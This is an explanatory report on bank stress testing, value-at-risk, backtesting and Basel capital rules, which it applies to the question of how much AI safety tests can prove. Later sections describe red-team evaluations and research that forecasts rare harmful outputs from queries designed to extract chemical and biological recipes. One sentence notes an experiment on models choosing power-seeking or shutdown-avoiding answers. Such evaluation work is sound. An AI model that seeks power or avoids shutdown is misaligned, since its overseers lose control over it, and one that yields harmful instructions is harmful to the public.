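# Stress Testing and Model Risk Management from Finance, Applied to AI

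## Why banks test their models against crises

A stress test estimates what would happen to a bank, or a whole banking system, under severe conditions such as a deep recession or a collapse in house prices. The tests that banks and public authorities ran before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 gave almost no warning of it. Supervisors, the officials who oversee banks, then rebuilt the practice and made it one of their main tools. They also wrote guidance on how banks should check and govern their mathematical models (the American version dates from 2011). Both efforts respond to the risk that a model will work well for years and then fail in the crisis for which the bank needed it. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, as people come to rely on it in conditions where nobody has tested it.

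### What a risk model does

A bank owns thousands of loans, bonds and other contracts, whose value changes with interest rates, share prices and borrowers' finances. A risk model uses information about all of these to estimate how much the bank might lose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data to produce numerical estimates. It adds that every model simplifies the world and rests on assumptions. Model risk is the harm that can result when people act on a model that is wrong, or use a sound one for the wrong purpose.

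In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, asked for a "4:15 Report" that would combine the firm's market risks and show how much it could lose if the next day went fairly badly. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, described this in a speech, *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009). JP Morgan became an early user of value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. One simple way to estimate it is to collect past price changes, assume that tomorrow's will resemble them, and calculate how much the portfolio would lose on the rare bad days. The quality of the estimate is therefore limited by the quality of the data collected.

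### The "25 standard deviation" days

In August 2007, some investment funds that traded by mathematical rules lost heavily within days. Khandani and Lo, financial economists who studied the episode, cite losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some funds with long records of steady profit. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that his firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

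A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. On the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve of elementary statistics, large multiples of sigma become rare extremely fast. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often a trading day with a loss of each size should occur:

| Size of loss | Expected about once in |
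|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 trading days |
| 3 sigma | 3 years |
| 4 sigma | 126 years |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

The universe is less than 14 billion years old. Haldane offered a simpler explanation than bad luck: "the model was wrong".

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the reasoning behind that verdict. Nassim Taleb applies it in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) to an earlier case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998 and at least two of whose partners blamed a 10-sigma event. Suppose that only two descriptions of the market are possible: a normal curve, and a fat-tailed curve on which extreme moves are much more common. Then:

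odds on the normal curve after the event = odds before the event × (probability of the event on the normal curve ÷ its probability on the fat-tailed curve)

The chance of a 10-sigma loss is about 1 in 10^23 on the normal curve, but about 1 in 4,800 on a standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. After one such loss, someone who had favoured the normal curve by a million to one would favour the fat-tailed curve by more than 20 trillion to one. A report of a 10-sigma loss is therefore much stronger evidence that the normal curve is the wrong model than that the market did something extraordinarily rare, and a report of a 25-sigma loss is stronger still.

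One defence is that real losses have fat tails. On the fat-tailed curve just mentioned, a 25-sigma day comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but believable, and bad days in markets tend to cluster. Dowd and colleagues therefore dismiss the defence too quickly when they argue that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would leave such a day practically impossible. But the defence abandons the normal curve, so it concedes that the model was wrong. The economist John Kay reads Viniar more charitably, as meaning that prices had moved much further than anything his risk managers had known. Kay also notes that Viniar's successor used similar language after the crisis, calling the result a "20-plus standard deviation" event when Switzerland stopped holding down the value of the franc in 2015.

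### Haldane's diagnosis

Haldane traced the failure to three causes, starting with short memory. Banks had fitted their models to what he called the Golden Decade, roughly 1998 to 2007, when the British economy was unusually calm. Measured by standard deviation, annual growth in national output varied more than four times as much over records going back to 1857 as it did in those ten years, and inflation varied about seven times as much. British supervisors required banks to simulate the kind of shock that comes once in 25 years. Based on the 25 years before 2007, such a shock meant a 1.4% fall in output, compared with an average of 3.8% over the full record.

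The standard deviation of monthly changes in British share prices was 4.1% both in the Golden Decade and over three centuries, so a modeller who compared only standard deviations would have seen no difference. But the extremes differed. Kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails of a distribution are, was 16 times higher over the long record. Haldane linked the neglect of such extremes to "disaster myopia", the tendency to give an event a lower probability the longer ago it last happened, and eventually to treat that probability as zero. He said supervisors were as prone to this as banks.

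Longer records can't help banks test new products, which don't have them. Asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid out of a pool of loans such as mortgages, were one example. Because they were new, banks commonly assumed that they would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, made the same assumption and simulated a severe shock starting in February 2007. They applied the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, which date essentially from the Great Depression, and cut the prices of the surviving bonds by three times their worst annual fall since 1990. The actual outcome was worse for every rating except the highest.

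Haldane's second cause was the neglect of knock-on effects. A bank's losses depend on the institutions it deals with, and on those they deal with in turn. Investments that normally move independently also tend to fall together in a crisis, so spreading money among them protects the bank less than its model implies. When Haldane recalculated value-at-risk for large British banks assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the median estimate rose by around 40%. Borio and colleagues argue that most stress-testing models represent a crisis as the result of a very large outside shock, whereas in a fragile system an ordinary shock is enough because each bank's response adds to the pressure on the rest. They studied 43 banking crises in 30 countries and found that, on average, the crisis began before output had fallen much. Models estimated from average past relationships miss this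 behaviour, so they tend to perform worst in the conditions that stress tests are meant to examine.

The third cause was incentives. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the British supervisor, asked a group of banks which stresses they routinely tested, and the stresses turned out to be very modest. One banker explained that nobody had a reason to show management a severe one, because if such a shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This was one remark at one meeting, but a later exercise also suggests that banks did not take stress testing seriously. When the authorities asked banks to work out the effect of a downturn like the one then under way, some replied that a new test would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress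 tests to manage their regulators and hardly at all to manage risk.

Tests run by public bodies did no better. Borio and colleagues knew of no such test of a whole financial system that had detected the build-up to the crisis. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund said in a report on Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months. In *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), Alfaro and Drehmann compared simple tests with a large sample of past banking crises. They found that scenarios based on a country's own history were mostly too mild, unless its economy was already weak when the crisis began.

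### Risk, uncertainty and capital

Better data and harsher assumptions can repair some of these faults, but they cannot supply probabilities where none are available. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar ones. An insurer covering many similar houses can predict its total losses closely without knowing which house will burn, but the first collapse of a new kind of security belongs to no such group. Knight did not think the distinction was perfectly sharp, since even judgments about unusual situations show some regularity when someone collects enough of them.

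Haldane argued that the failure of the models in 2007 and 2008 moved whole markets from risk to uncertainty. Once traders stopped trusting the odds they had been using, they had no agreed way to price what they owned. In theory, prices under uncertainty can settle anywhere within a range and tend to fall below what the assets are worth. Haldane thought many prices in early 2009 fitted this description.

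A bank's capital protects it against unexpected losses. *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) describes capital as a source of funding, chiefly the shareholders' stake, and warns against thinking of it as money set aside. The bank has to repay its deposits and borrowing, but not its capital. A bank with £100 of assets might be funded by £94 of deposits and debt and £6 of capital. If £4 of its loans go bad, the shareholders' stake shrinks to £2 and the depositors lose nothing. If £7 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

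A capital buffer is the part of this funding above the minimum that regulators require. It is there to absorb losses and, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), to give banks something to draw on in a downturn so that they have less need to cut lending. Such cuts would make the downturn worse. A buffer is useful under uncertainty because it works whatever caused the loss, even if nobody predicted the event. But a bank that underestimates its possible losses will tend to choose a buffer that is too small.

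### General-purpose AI and distribution shift

General-purpose AI means a model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks its developer did not individually specify. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, similarly describes a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. One such model may draft letters for a law firm, write software and answer a bank's customers. This is a looser sense of "model" than the one banks use. A bank's value-at-risk model estimates one quantity, which the bank can later compare with the actual loss. A language model's output may be advice, computer code or an action taken through other software, and often cannot be checked against a single later figure.

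Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it is used on. An example from banking is a loss model fitted to the Golden Decade and then used in 2008. General-purpose AI learns from far broader data, but distribution shift affects it too. The Inside Privacy summary *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that current models perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. Testers can at least choose a language in advance and test the model in it. A crisis may combine familiar elements in a way that appears in neither the training data nor the tests, so developers and users have no record of how the model behaves under those conditions.

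### What a stress test relies on

Borio and colleagues divide any financial stress test into four parts: the exposures under stress, the scenario, a model that works out the consequences, and a measure of the outcome. The test protects nobody unless something follows from the result. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), guidance from the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, accordingly ties tests to the resources a bank would need to absorb its losses, and asks authorities to consider how they will respond to any shortfall. Put together, a bank stress test relies on five things:

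1. A scenario, meaning a described set of adverse conditions, such as a fall of a third in house prices together with a doubling of unemployment.
2. A known exposure. The bank has to know what it owns and owes, and to whom, or it cannot tell what the scenario would touch.
3. A measure of loss. For banks this is money, usually expressed as the capital left after the shock, and a model connects it to the scenario.
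4. A buffer to absorb the loss, with a threshold below which the bank counts as too weak.
5. An authority that can act on the result, for instance by making the bank raise capital or reduce its risks.

Before 2007, banks had all five parts in some form, but most were weak. The scenarios were mild, and the measures of loss came from calm years. Banks struggled to add up exposures across their own balance sheets and could not see the exposures of the firms they dealt with. In 2009, during the crisis, American supervisors ran a stress test that was an early attempt to put the parts together properly. For general-purpose AI, the question throughout this report is which of the five exist at all.

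## Value-at-risk, its stressed version and backtesting

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors kept value-at-risk as a measure of loss but made banks calculate it again using data from a year of turmoil. They also kept backtesting, an older check that compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. The statistics behind backtesting apply to AI almost unchanged. The stressed version of value-at-risk is harder to adapt because it needs data from a past crisis, which are much harder to find for AI than for banks.

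### How a bank calculates value-at-risk

International rules on bank capital have long used value-at-risk at the 99% level over ten trading days. If that figure is £5 million, the model implies that a bank with an unchanged portfolio will lose more than that in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, but the figure doesn't show how much more.

Banks may choose their own method. A common one is historical simulation, which works as follows:

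1. The bank looks up how much each relevant interest rate, share price, exchange rate and so on changed on each of the last 250 trading days, which is about a year. These rates and prices are its risk factors.
2. It applies each day's changes, all together, to the portfolio it owns today. This gives 250 possible results for tomorrow.
3. It sorts the results from worst to best. One percent of 250 is 2.5, so the 99% one-day value-at-risk lies between the second-worst and third-worst losses.
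4. It multiplies the answer by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to get from one day to ten.

The last step is a shortcut that is accurate if each day's result is unrelated to the previous day's. In a crisis, bad days tend to follow bad days, so ten-day losses can be larger than the shortcut implies. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) allowed banks to use the shortcut but required them to justify it periodically to their supervisors.

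Under this method, value-at-risk falls in calm periods even if the portfolio stays the same. Quiet days gradually replace the bad days of the last crisis in the 250-day window, and after a year of calm the second- and third-worst losses in the window are small. The bank then needs less capital for the same portfolio, or can take on a larger portfolio with the same capital. When a crisis arrives, large losses enter the window, value-at-risk jumps, and the bank needs more capital when it is hardest to raise. It may have to sell assets into a falling market, which pushes prices down further. Economists call a rule procyclical if it amplifies booms and busts in this way.

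A longer window makes the estimate steadier but slower to react when markets change. The rules require a window of at least one year. A bank can also lower its value-at-risk by changing the model, as JPMorgan did in 2012.

### The Basel 2.5 charge

During the crisis most banks lost far more on their trading books, the assets they hold in order to trade, than the minimum capital that supervisors had required for them. The Basel Committee therefore introduced stressed value-at-risk, which is value-at-risk for today's portfolio, calculated with data from a past year of crisis. People in banking call this set of changes Basel 2.5, and banks had to comply by the end of 2011. The charge for market risk became:

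charge = max(VaR, m × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, m × average stressed VaR)

Here VaR is the previous day's figure, stressed VaR is the latest available one, and each average covers the last 60 business days. The multiplier m is at least 3. A supervisor may set it higher for a bank with poor risk management, and poor backtesting results can add as much as 1 to it. Because m is so large, the average normally determines the charge, and the latest figure does so only if it is more than m times the average.

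An example shows the effect. Suppose that a portfolio is worth £100 million and its returns follow a normal curve. Daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily returns, is 0.2% now and was 0.6% in the crisis year. On the normal curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Ten-day value-at-risk is therefore

£100 million × 0.2% × 2.33 × 3.16 = £1.47 million,

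and stressed value-at-risk is three times that, £4.41 million. The table gives the charge in the current calm year and in a new crisis that is as bad as the old one. It assumes that m stays at 3 and that the averages equal the latest figures.

| £ million | Calm year | New crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 1.47 | 4.41 |
| Stressed value-at-risk | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| Charge without the stressed part | 4.4 | 13.2 |
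| Charge under Basel 2.5 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

In the calm year the new rule raises the charge from £4.4 million to £17.7 million. It also makes the charge less procyclical. When the crisis comes, the charge rises by half instead of tripling as it would without the stressed part, because the bank has already been holding capital for a crisis. The older charge of £4.4 million would have been poor protection. In a market as volatile as the crisis year, about one ten-day period in a hundred would produce a loss large enough to use it up, even if returns followed the normal curve, and real losses have fatter tails.

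### Choosing the crisis year

The crisis data must come from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress that is relevant to the bank's portfolio, and the supervisor must approve the choice. The Basel Committee suggested 2007/2008 as suitable for many portfolios, but told banks to consider other periods. A bank that owned mainly government bonds might have made money in 2008, when frightened investors bought them. Its worst year might be one like 1994, when bond markets fell.

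The European Banking Authority's *Draft Guidelines on Stressed Value At Risk (Stressed VaR)* (2011) described two ways of finding the year. A bank could rely mainly on judgement, considering which risks it now runs and when they last caused trouble. It could also search systematically, for example by running its value-at-risk model on successive 12-month periods and picking the one that gives the highest figure for the current portfolio. The EBA preferred the systematic search where possible. Because running a full model over decades of data takes a lot of computing, banks could also use judgement to shortlist periods and then search only those.

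A bank's portfolio changes daily, so the chosen year may become unsuitable within months. The EBA wanted the choice reviewed at least once a year, and more often for banks whose positions changed quickly. It also asked banks to watch for new positions that greatly reduced the stressed figure. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Stressed VaR-based measure* (2013) requires each bank to explain how the chosen year fits the "directional bias" of its portfolio, meaning whether it gains or loses when prices fall. The stressed figure cannot be lower than the ordinary one, and the Federal Reserve can impose a different year.

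The stress periods at the largest American banks "vary markedly and change frequently", according to *US banks' internal stress tests vary*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net. This variation may be reasonable, because banks with different portfolios are vulnerable in different years. But it makes their stressed figures hard to compare, and each bank has a financial interest in finding a year that its supervisor will accept and that isn't too expensive.

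A deeper limitation is that stressed value-at-risk uses only market movements that have already happened. Supervisors can write a scenario about a crisis without precedent, but there is no price data from such a crisis for a bank to use.

### Expected shortfall and missing data

Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk but very different risks. Suppose each has a 99% value-at-risk of £5 million, but in the worst 1% of cases one loses about £6 million and the other about £60 million. A bank that looks only at value-at-risk would treat them as equally risky, and would have a reason to prefer the second if it earned slightly more in normal times.

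Expected shortfall addresses this problem by averaging the losses that are worse than a chosen percentile. The Basel Committee's later standard, *Internal models approach*, sets capital using expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. On a normal curve, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as 99% value-at-risk, so the change makes little difference to a portfolio with thin tails. On the fat-tailed Student's t curve that Taleb used, expected shortfall at 97.5% is about 11% higher than 99% value-at-risk.

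The new measure is itself based on a period of stress. The bank has to use the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most, from a period going back at least to 2007. It must also allow for the time it would need to sell or hedge each kind of asset in difficult conditions. This is 10 days for shares in large companies, 20 days for those in small ones, and 60 days for the extra interest that risky companies pay on their bonds.

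A practical problem is that some of today's risk factors didn't exist in 2008, or nobody recorded them properly. The Basel Committee solved this with a reduced set of risk factors, containing only those with a long enough history. The bank calculates:

ES = ES(reduced, stress) × max(1, ES(full, current) ÷ ES(reduced, current))

In this formula, "stress" means the crisis year and "current" means the last 12 months. Suppose the reduced set gives an expected shortfall of £10 million in the crisis year and £4 million now, while the full set gives £5 million now. The ratio is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, so the final figure is £12.5 million. The reduced set must produce at least 75% of the full set's expected shortfall on average over the preceding 12 weeks, and it passes here with 80%.

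The bank assumes that the missing factors would add the same proportion to its losses in a crisis as they do now. It lacks the historical data on those factors that it would need to confirm this. The assumption may fail for new products in particular, as it did when banks treated asset-backed securities like company bonds.

Some risk factors lack adequate data even for the present. The Committee calls them non-modellable, and banks must hold a separate amount of capital for them. For each one, the bank writes a stress scenario at least as prudent as the 97.5% standard applied to a crisis, and assumes that exiting the position would take at least 20 days. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. Holding this capital costs the bank money, which gives it a reason to collect better data or give up the position.

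The new standard also limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by spreading its investments. Half the weight goes to the model's full estimate, which lets gains in one market offset losses in another. The other half goes to the sum of separate estimates for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit, with no offsetting between them. This is a blunt response to Haldane's point that markets fall together in a crisis.

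In December 2026, however, banks in the US, the EU and the UK that use their own models still follow the older system of value-at-risk plus stressed value-at-risk. The new standard is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The European Commission postponed it for two years, the longest delay that EU law allowed, and will soften it with temporary adjustments for three years from 1 January 2027. In its explanation of the adjustments, the Commission expected the UK to introduce the simpler standardised method in 2027 and the internal models in 2028. American regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 that departs from the international standard. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Federal Reserve plans to vote on final capital rules on 10 December.

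### Backtesting

A bank can check its model against each trading day's result. If the model is right, the loss should exceed one-day 99% value-at-risk on about one day in a hundred, or 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors call such a day an exception. They use one-day figures because a bank's portfolio changes too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

Even one day's result needs care. Trading during the day can produce a loss that the model never tried to predict, and fee income can hide a loss that it should have predicted. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* therefore requires two counts. One uses the bank's actual results, and the other uses the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's portfolio. The higher count decides the outcome:

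- Green zone, 0 to 4 exceptions: the supervisor sees little cause for concern.
- Amber zone (also called yellow), 5 to 9 exceptions: the model may be wrong, and the bank's multiplier rises with each exception.
- Red zone, 10 or more exceptions: the model is almost certainly wrong, and the multiplier rises to its maximum.

Under Basel 2.5 the maximum increase takes the multiplier from 3 to 4. In the new standard the range is from 1.5 to 2.

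The test's weakness is that 250 days is too small a sample. The Basel Committee itself published the probabilities. In the table below, coverage is the share of days on which the loss actually stays within the model's estimate.

| True coverage | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Chance of landing in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |
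| 96% | 10 | 3% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but still passes 44% of the time. A stricter test would reject accurate models more often. An accurate model already has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, and that chance would rise to 24% if supervisors allowed only three exceptions. If supervisors applied the same statistical rule to 1,000 days of data, the 98% model would pass only about one time in ten. But collecting that data takes four years, during which the bank will probably have changed both its portfolio and its model.

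These calculations also treat the days as independent, with the same chance of an exception on each, but in a crisis exceptions come in clusters. The £100 million portfolio from the earlier example has a one-day value-at-risk of £465,000 in the calm year. If daily volatility suddenly rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, losses will exceed that amount on about 22% of days. The bank should then expect four or five exceptions in the first month, compared with 0.2 under its model. Backtesting would reveal the failure quickly, but only after the bank had suffered the losses. With the multiplier at 4 and both averages at their crisis level, the bank's capital charge would then reach £35.3 million, twice the calm-year charge. The penalty thus brings back some of the procyclicality that stressed value-at-risk removed.

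Nobody backtests the stressed figure. It estimates what the bank would lose if a past crisis came back, and results from ordinary trading days can't be used to check that estimate. The penalty depends only on ordinary value-at-risk, under both Basel 2.5 and the new standard. The Basel Committee acknowledges a similar problem with another required model, which estimates losses from defaults at a 99.9% level over one year. A bank would see an exception about once in a thousand years, so the Committee says direct backtesting is impossible. Banks and supervisors have to rely on indirect evidence such as stress tests, which must not be "limited to the range of events experienced historically".

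### What a clean test record proves about AI

An AI developer running a safety test is in much the same position as a supervisor counting exceptions. The developer gives the model n prompts, counts the failures (often zero), and tries to infer how often the model will fail in use.

Zero failures don't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

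(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a new operation, provided n is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3%. For a bank, even a full year without exceptions would only show that the exception rate is below 1.2%, which is not enough to establish 99% coverage.

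*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 requests, the bound is 0.14%. To get the bound below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. A model that failed at that rate would still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

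Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A modest test can be good evidence about everyday misbehaviour, though it is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds by about 14 to 1 towards the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it shifts the odds by only 1.3 to 1. For rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%, the result is practically no evidence.

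A skilled attack can be much more informative than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. The result is informative because the two percentages differ. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of both kinds would give no evidence about whether a model is safe.

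The 3/n bound requires independent tests, and five hundred rewordings of one request are not independent. It also holds only for conditions like those tested, so if the test prompts come from ordinary use, the bound covers only ordinary use. Banks have the same problem when they backtest in a calm year, but every trading day gives them another real outcome, whereas an AI developer testing before release has only the prompts that somebody chose.

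### Forecasting failures rarer than the test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to get more information out of a test with no failures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A developer can measure this probability even when every answer in the test was safe, and can see how close the worst queries came to causing a failure.

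The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how bad the worst query will be among many more queries.

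Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 0.06% chance of producing a harmful answer, which corresponds to a score of about −2, and the line has a slope of −2. Going from 1,000 queries to 100,000 then raises the highest expected score to about 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. A developer who saw nothing alarming in the test would learn that real users will probably find a query that produces a harmful answer about half the time.

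To check the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 queries for each, designed to extract instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest.

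These results are useful, but a risk manager would also want to know about the other cases. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. The method did better at estimating how many queries would be dangerous, with a typical error of a factor of six or seven. It also worked in a separate experiment on whether models given different instructions would choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and may not reflect how a model acts when it writes its own answers.

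Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, and always to queries from the same source as the test, so they did not study distribution shift. Later work suggests that this is a serious gap. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that carried a toxicity label, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. One explanation is that a test can miss a rare kind of input, and a line fitted to the common prompts contains no information about it. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

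To improve forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model and leave the forecasting method alone. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the result in the deployment. In two artificial settings, this lowered the worst-case risk and cut the squared forecast error, by a factor of about 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and about 14 in a grid with hidden traps. Whether it would work for a commercial model and a broad range of harms is still unknown.

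A developer who wants to know the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence, normally has to sample a huge number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages. They find the level of misbehaviour that, for instance, the worst tenth of prompts exceed, generate more prompts that exceed it, and repeat. Three stages of one in ten reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often a model would ramble at extreme length. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and their estimates varied substantially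 when they changed it. They warn against treating the estimates as rates for real use. The probability of a failure depends on the inputs as well as the model, so a developer who wants the probability for a crisis needs to know what people would ask in one.

### Why most AI has no crisis year

Banks can calculate stressed value-at-risk because market prices were routinely recorded throughout 2008. A price change also converts directly into a gain or loss, so a bank can work out what today's portfolio would have lost in 2008, even if it owned none of those assets at the time.

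The AI equivalent of stressed value-at-risk would be to run today's model on the inputs of a past crisis and compare its answers with the actual outcomes. This is possible for some uses. For example, a lender that uses AI to predict which borrowers will default could test its current model on its loan files from 2007, if it still has them and a record of who defaulted.

Most uses of general-purpose AI have no such record. Large language models came into mass use only at the end of 2022, so there are no logs of what people asked them during the banking crisis of 2008 or the market panic of March 2020. Developers could write such questions themselves, but they would be guessing what frightened people ask. They would also have trouble grading the answers. If a depositor asks whether to take her savings out of a bank rumoured to be in trouble, there is no record of how the model's advice would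 have turned out, because nobody received it at the time. The advice might also change the outcome, since a bank can fail if many depositors are told to withdraw their money at once.

Replaying an old crisis is also a flawed test for a language model. The model was probably trained on thousands of articles and books written after 2008, so it may already contain the information that Lehman Brothers failed and which investments recovered. Good answers about 2008 would then be weak evidence of how the model would handle a crisis that nobody has yet described. Value-at-risk doesn't have this problem, because the bank decides exactly which data go into the calculation.

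Companies could start building the missing record now. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, which would show whether the model was getting closer to a failure as users' questions changed. If companies also kept the questions, answers and outcomes from the next large disruption, they could test later models on a crisis. Banks have an incentive to collect such data because, without it, they can be required to hold capital against a risk factor up to the maximum possible loss. Companies generally face no financial penalty for offering a language model with no crisis record.

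## Supervisory stress tests of bank capital

A supervisory stress test covers the whole bank, whereas stressed value-at-risk covers only its trading positions. The test includes mortgages, credit cards and business loans, on which losses build up over years. The supervisor writes a scenario for the economy, estimates what each bank would lose and earn under it, and calculates how much capital would remain. The Federal Reserve has tested large American banks this way since 2009, and the Bank of England began regular tests of British banks in 2014.

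The main result is a ratio:

capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 capital is essentially the shareholders' stake. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, adjusted for how risky regulators consider them. Under American rules, US government bonds count at 0% of their value, most mortgages at 50% and most company loans at 100%, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

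### The 2026 American scenario

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* gives quarterly values for 28 variables over about three years. Sixteen describe the United States, and the rest cover growth, inflation and exchange rates in the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia. In the accompanying narrative, investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks, markets fall, households and companies cut spending, and a long recession follows.

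| Variable | End of 2025 | Worst or most extreme point |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% |
| National output | – | down 4.6% |
| House prices | – | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | – | down 39% |
| Share prices | – | down 58% |
| Three-month government interest rate | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| Ten-year government interest rate | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Extra interest on medium-grade company bonds | 1.0 points | 5.7 points |

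Written guides limit which scenarios officials can choose. In current conditions, unemployment in the scenario must reach at least 10%, and share prices must fall further if they have recently risen. The rule on share prices makes the test harsher in a boom, which works against the disaster myopia that Haldane described. American shares rose by about 16% during 2025, and the assumed fall increased from 50% in the 2025 test to 58% in the 2026 test.

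Several of the other figures come from a small model of the economy. The model calculates output from unemployment, and inflation from the weakness of demand. It then calculates the short-term interest rate with a Taylor rule, a formula for how a central bank responds to inflation and unemployment. In this model, higher unemployment lowers inflation, so interest rates fall in a recession.

Much of the scenario resembles 2008. The Federal Reserve notes that long-term interest rates fall by roughly as much as they did between 2007 and early 2009, and it matched the foreign recessions to the same period. Eight banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock, which the Federal Reserve applied to the positions they held on 17 October 2025. Ten banks each face the default of the firm whose failure would cost them most.

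### From the scenario to losses and income

The Federal Reserve estimates the losses with its own models, using detailed data that the banks submit. For most loans, the Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) gives the calculation for each quarter as:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank has $100 million of business loans, 2% of them default in a quarter, and the bank loses 40% of what the defaulters owe. The loss for that quarter is $0.8 million. The scenario changes these inputs. For example, higher unemployment makes more people default, and lower house prices reduce what the bank recovers when it sells a borrower's home.

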